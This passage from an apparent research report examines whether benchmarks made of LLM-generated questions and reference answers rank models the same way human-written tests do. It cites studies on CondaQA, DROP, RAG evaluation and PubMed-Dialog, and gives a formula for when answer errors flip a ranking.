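| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |

On CondaQA, GPT-4o went from last place to first. Self-bias is an unlikely cause, because GPT-4 Turbo, the closely related model that wrote the questions, itself fell from second place to fourth. Wrong reference responses are also unlikely to be the cause, since Gill and colleagues used only questions that one of them had judged valid, and people supplied the answers. A test can evidently misrank models even if it contains few errors, because easier questions help some models more than others. Chance may also have played a part, as the samples were small.

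On DROP, scores rose by 17 to 24 points and the models' ranking stayed the same. The best and worst models were 24 points apart on the human-written DROP questions, compared with 11 on CondaQA, so the ranking on CondaQA was easier to change.

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) is the study closest to PubMed-Dialog's situation. It tested systems that search a collection of documents and have a language model answer from what they find. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions with reference responses for each of four collections, two of which were internal documents of a software company. People had written another 94 to 100 questions for each collection.

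When the systems differed only in how much text they retrieved, the two sets of questions gave mostly the same ranking. The rank correlation averaged 0.84 for BLEU, a word-overlap score, and 0.67 for similarity in meaning. When the systems used different language models to write the answers, the rankings matched poorly and were partly reversed for some collections and scores.

Van Elburg and colleagues suggest two reasons. GPT-4o's questions were simpler and more specific than real users' questions, and its style may have favored its own answers. Neither would matter much when every system uses the same language model, because all the answers then have a similar style. Each comparison involved only four or five systems, and the team deliberately did not check the questions. Validation rounds might have improved the agreement, but they would have removed wrong answers rather than made the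 questions more like real users' questions.

PubMed-Dialog's main purpose is to compare different models, the case in which these rankings broke down.

The most recent check is *SHELF*, the September 2026 benchmark of synthetic library records. Its rankings carried over to Project Gutenberg passages and real catalogue records more reliably than its scores did, and the paper warns against reading the scores as accuracy on real catalogues. *SHELF* also warns that search programs tend to rank machine-written text above equivalent text by people, a bias that mixing generators can't remove. The benchmark mostly tests programs that sort and search documents, so it is weak evidence about dialogue.

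### When a ranking survives

The formula for the observed score explains much of this. The difference between two models is

(1 − e)(a_A − a_B) + e(b_A − b_B)

If both models match the wrong reference responses equally often, the second term is zero. Both scores are still wrong, but the errors only shrink the gap between the models by the factor 1 − e and don't change their order. The same reasoning applies to difficulty and style. If a test is 20 points too easy for every model, the scores are wrong as estimates of ability, but the ranking is still correct. The ranking becomes wrong when a flaw favors the weaker model by more than the real gap between the two.

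Rankings of very unequal models are therefore safe. Majurski and Matuszek's 13 models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4.1, and only a quite bad test would rank those two in the wrong order. Xu and colleagues found that their three leading models all put three weaker open models in the same order, even though they disagreed about which of the leading three was best. But a high correlation over a long list can hide swaps between adjacent models, and someone choosing between the two best models needs only the order of those two to be right.

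The remaining errors are also fairly unlikely to distort comparisons between versions of one system, as in the experiment with different retrieval settings, because the versions use similar wording and share most of their mistakes. The errors are most likely to distort comparisons between models that differ in their relationship to the generator.

By this standard, KEDiT's lead over the tuned Llama is believable. Both use the same base model, both learned GPT-4o's style from the same dialogues, and human graders ranked them in the same order. The tuned Llama's lead over the untuned one is weak evidence of how well either uses a source. If someone used PubMed-Dialog to compare a GPT model with a Claude model and found a two-point gap, GPT-4o's wording or mistakes could easily be the cause. To find out, people would have to check the reference responses on which the two models disagree.
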